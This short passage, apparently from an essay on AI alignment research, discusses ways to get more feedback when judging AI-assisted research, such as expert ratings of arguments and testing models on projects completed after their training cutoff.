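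There are several ways to get more feedback. Experts can rate individual arguments, since they agree on these much more than on research proposals. Carlsmith suggests first using AI to do large amounts of empirical work, including experiments on which methods help people catch bad reasoning, and then applying the best methods to conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing models on finished projects whose results appeared after the models' training ended, so that examiners know answers the models haven't seen. A developer could run that test now, but it would favour empirical work, because a question that a finished project has clearly answered was probably not one that people can only argue about.
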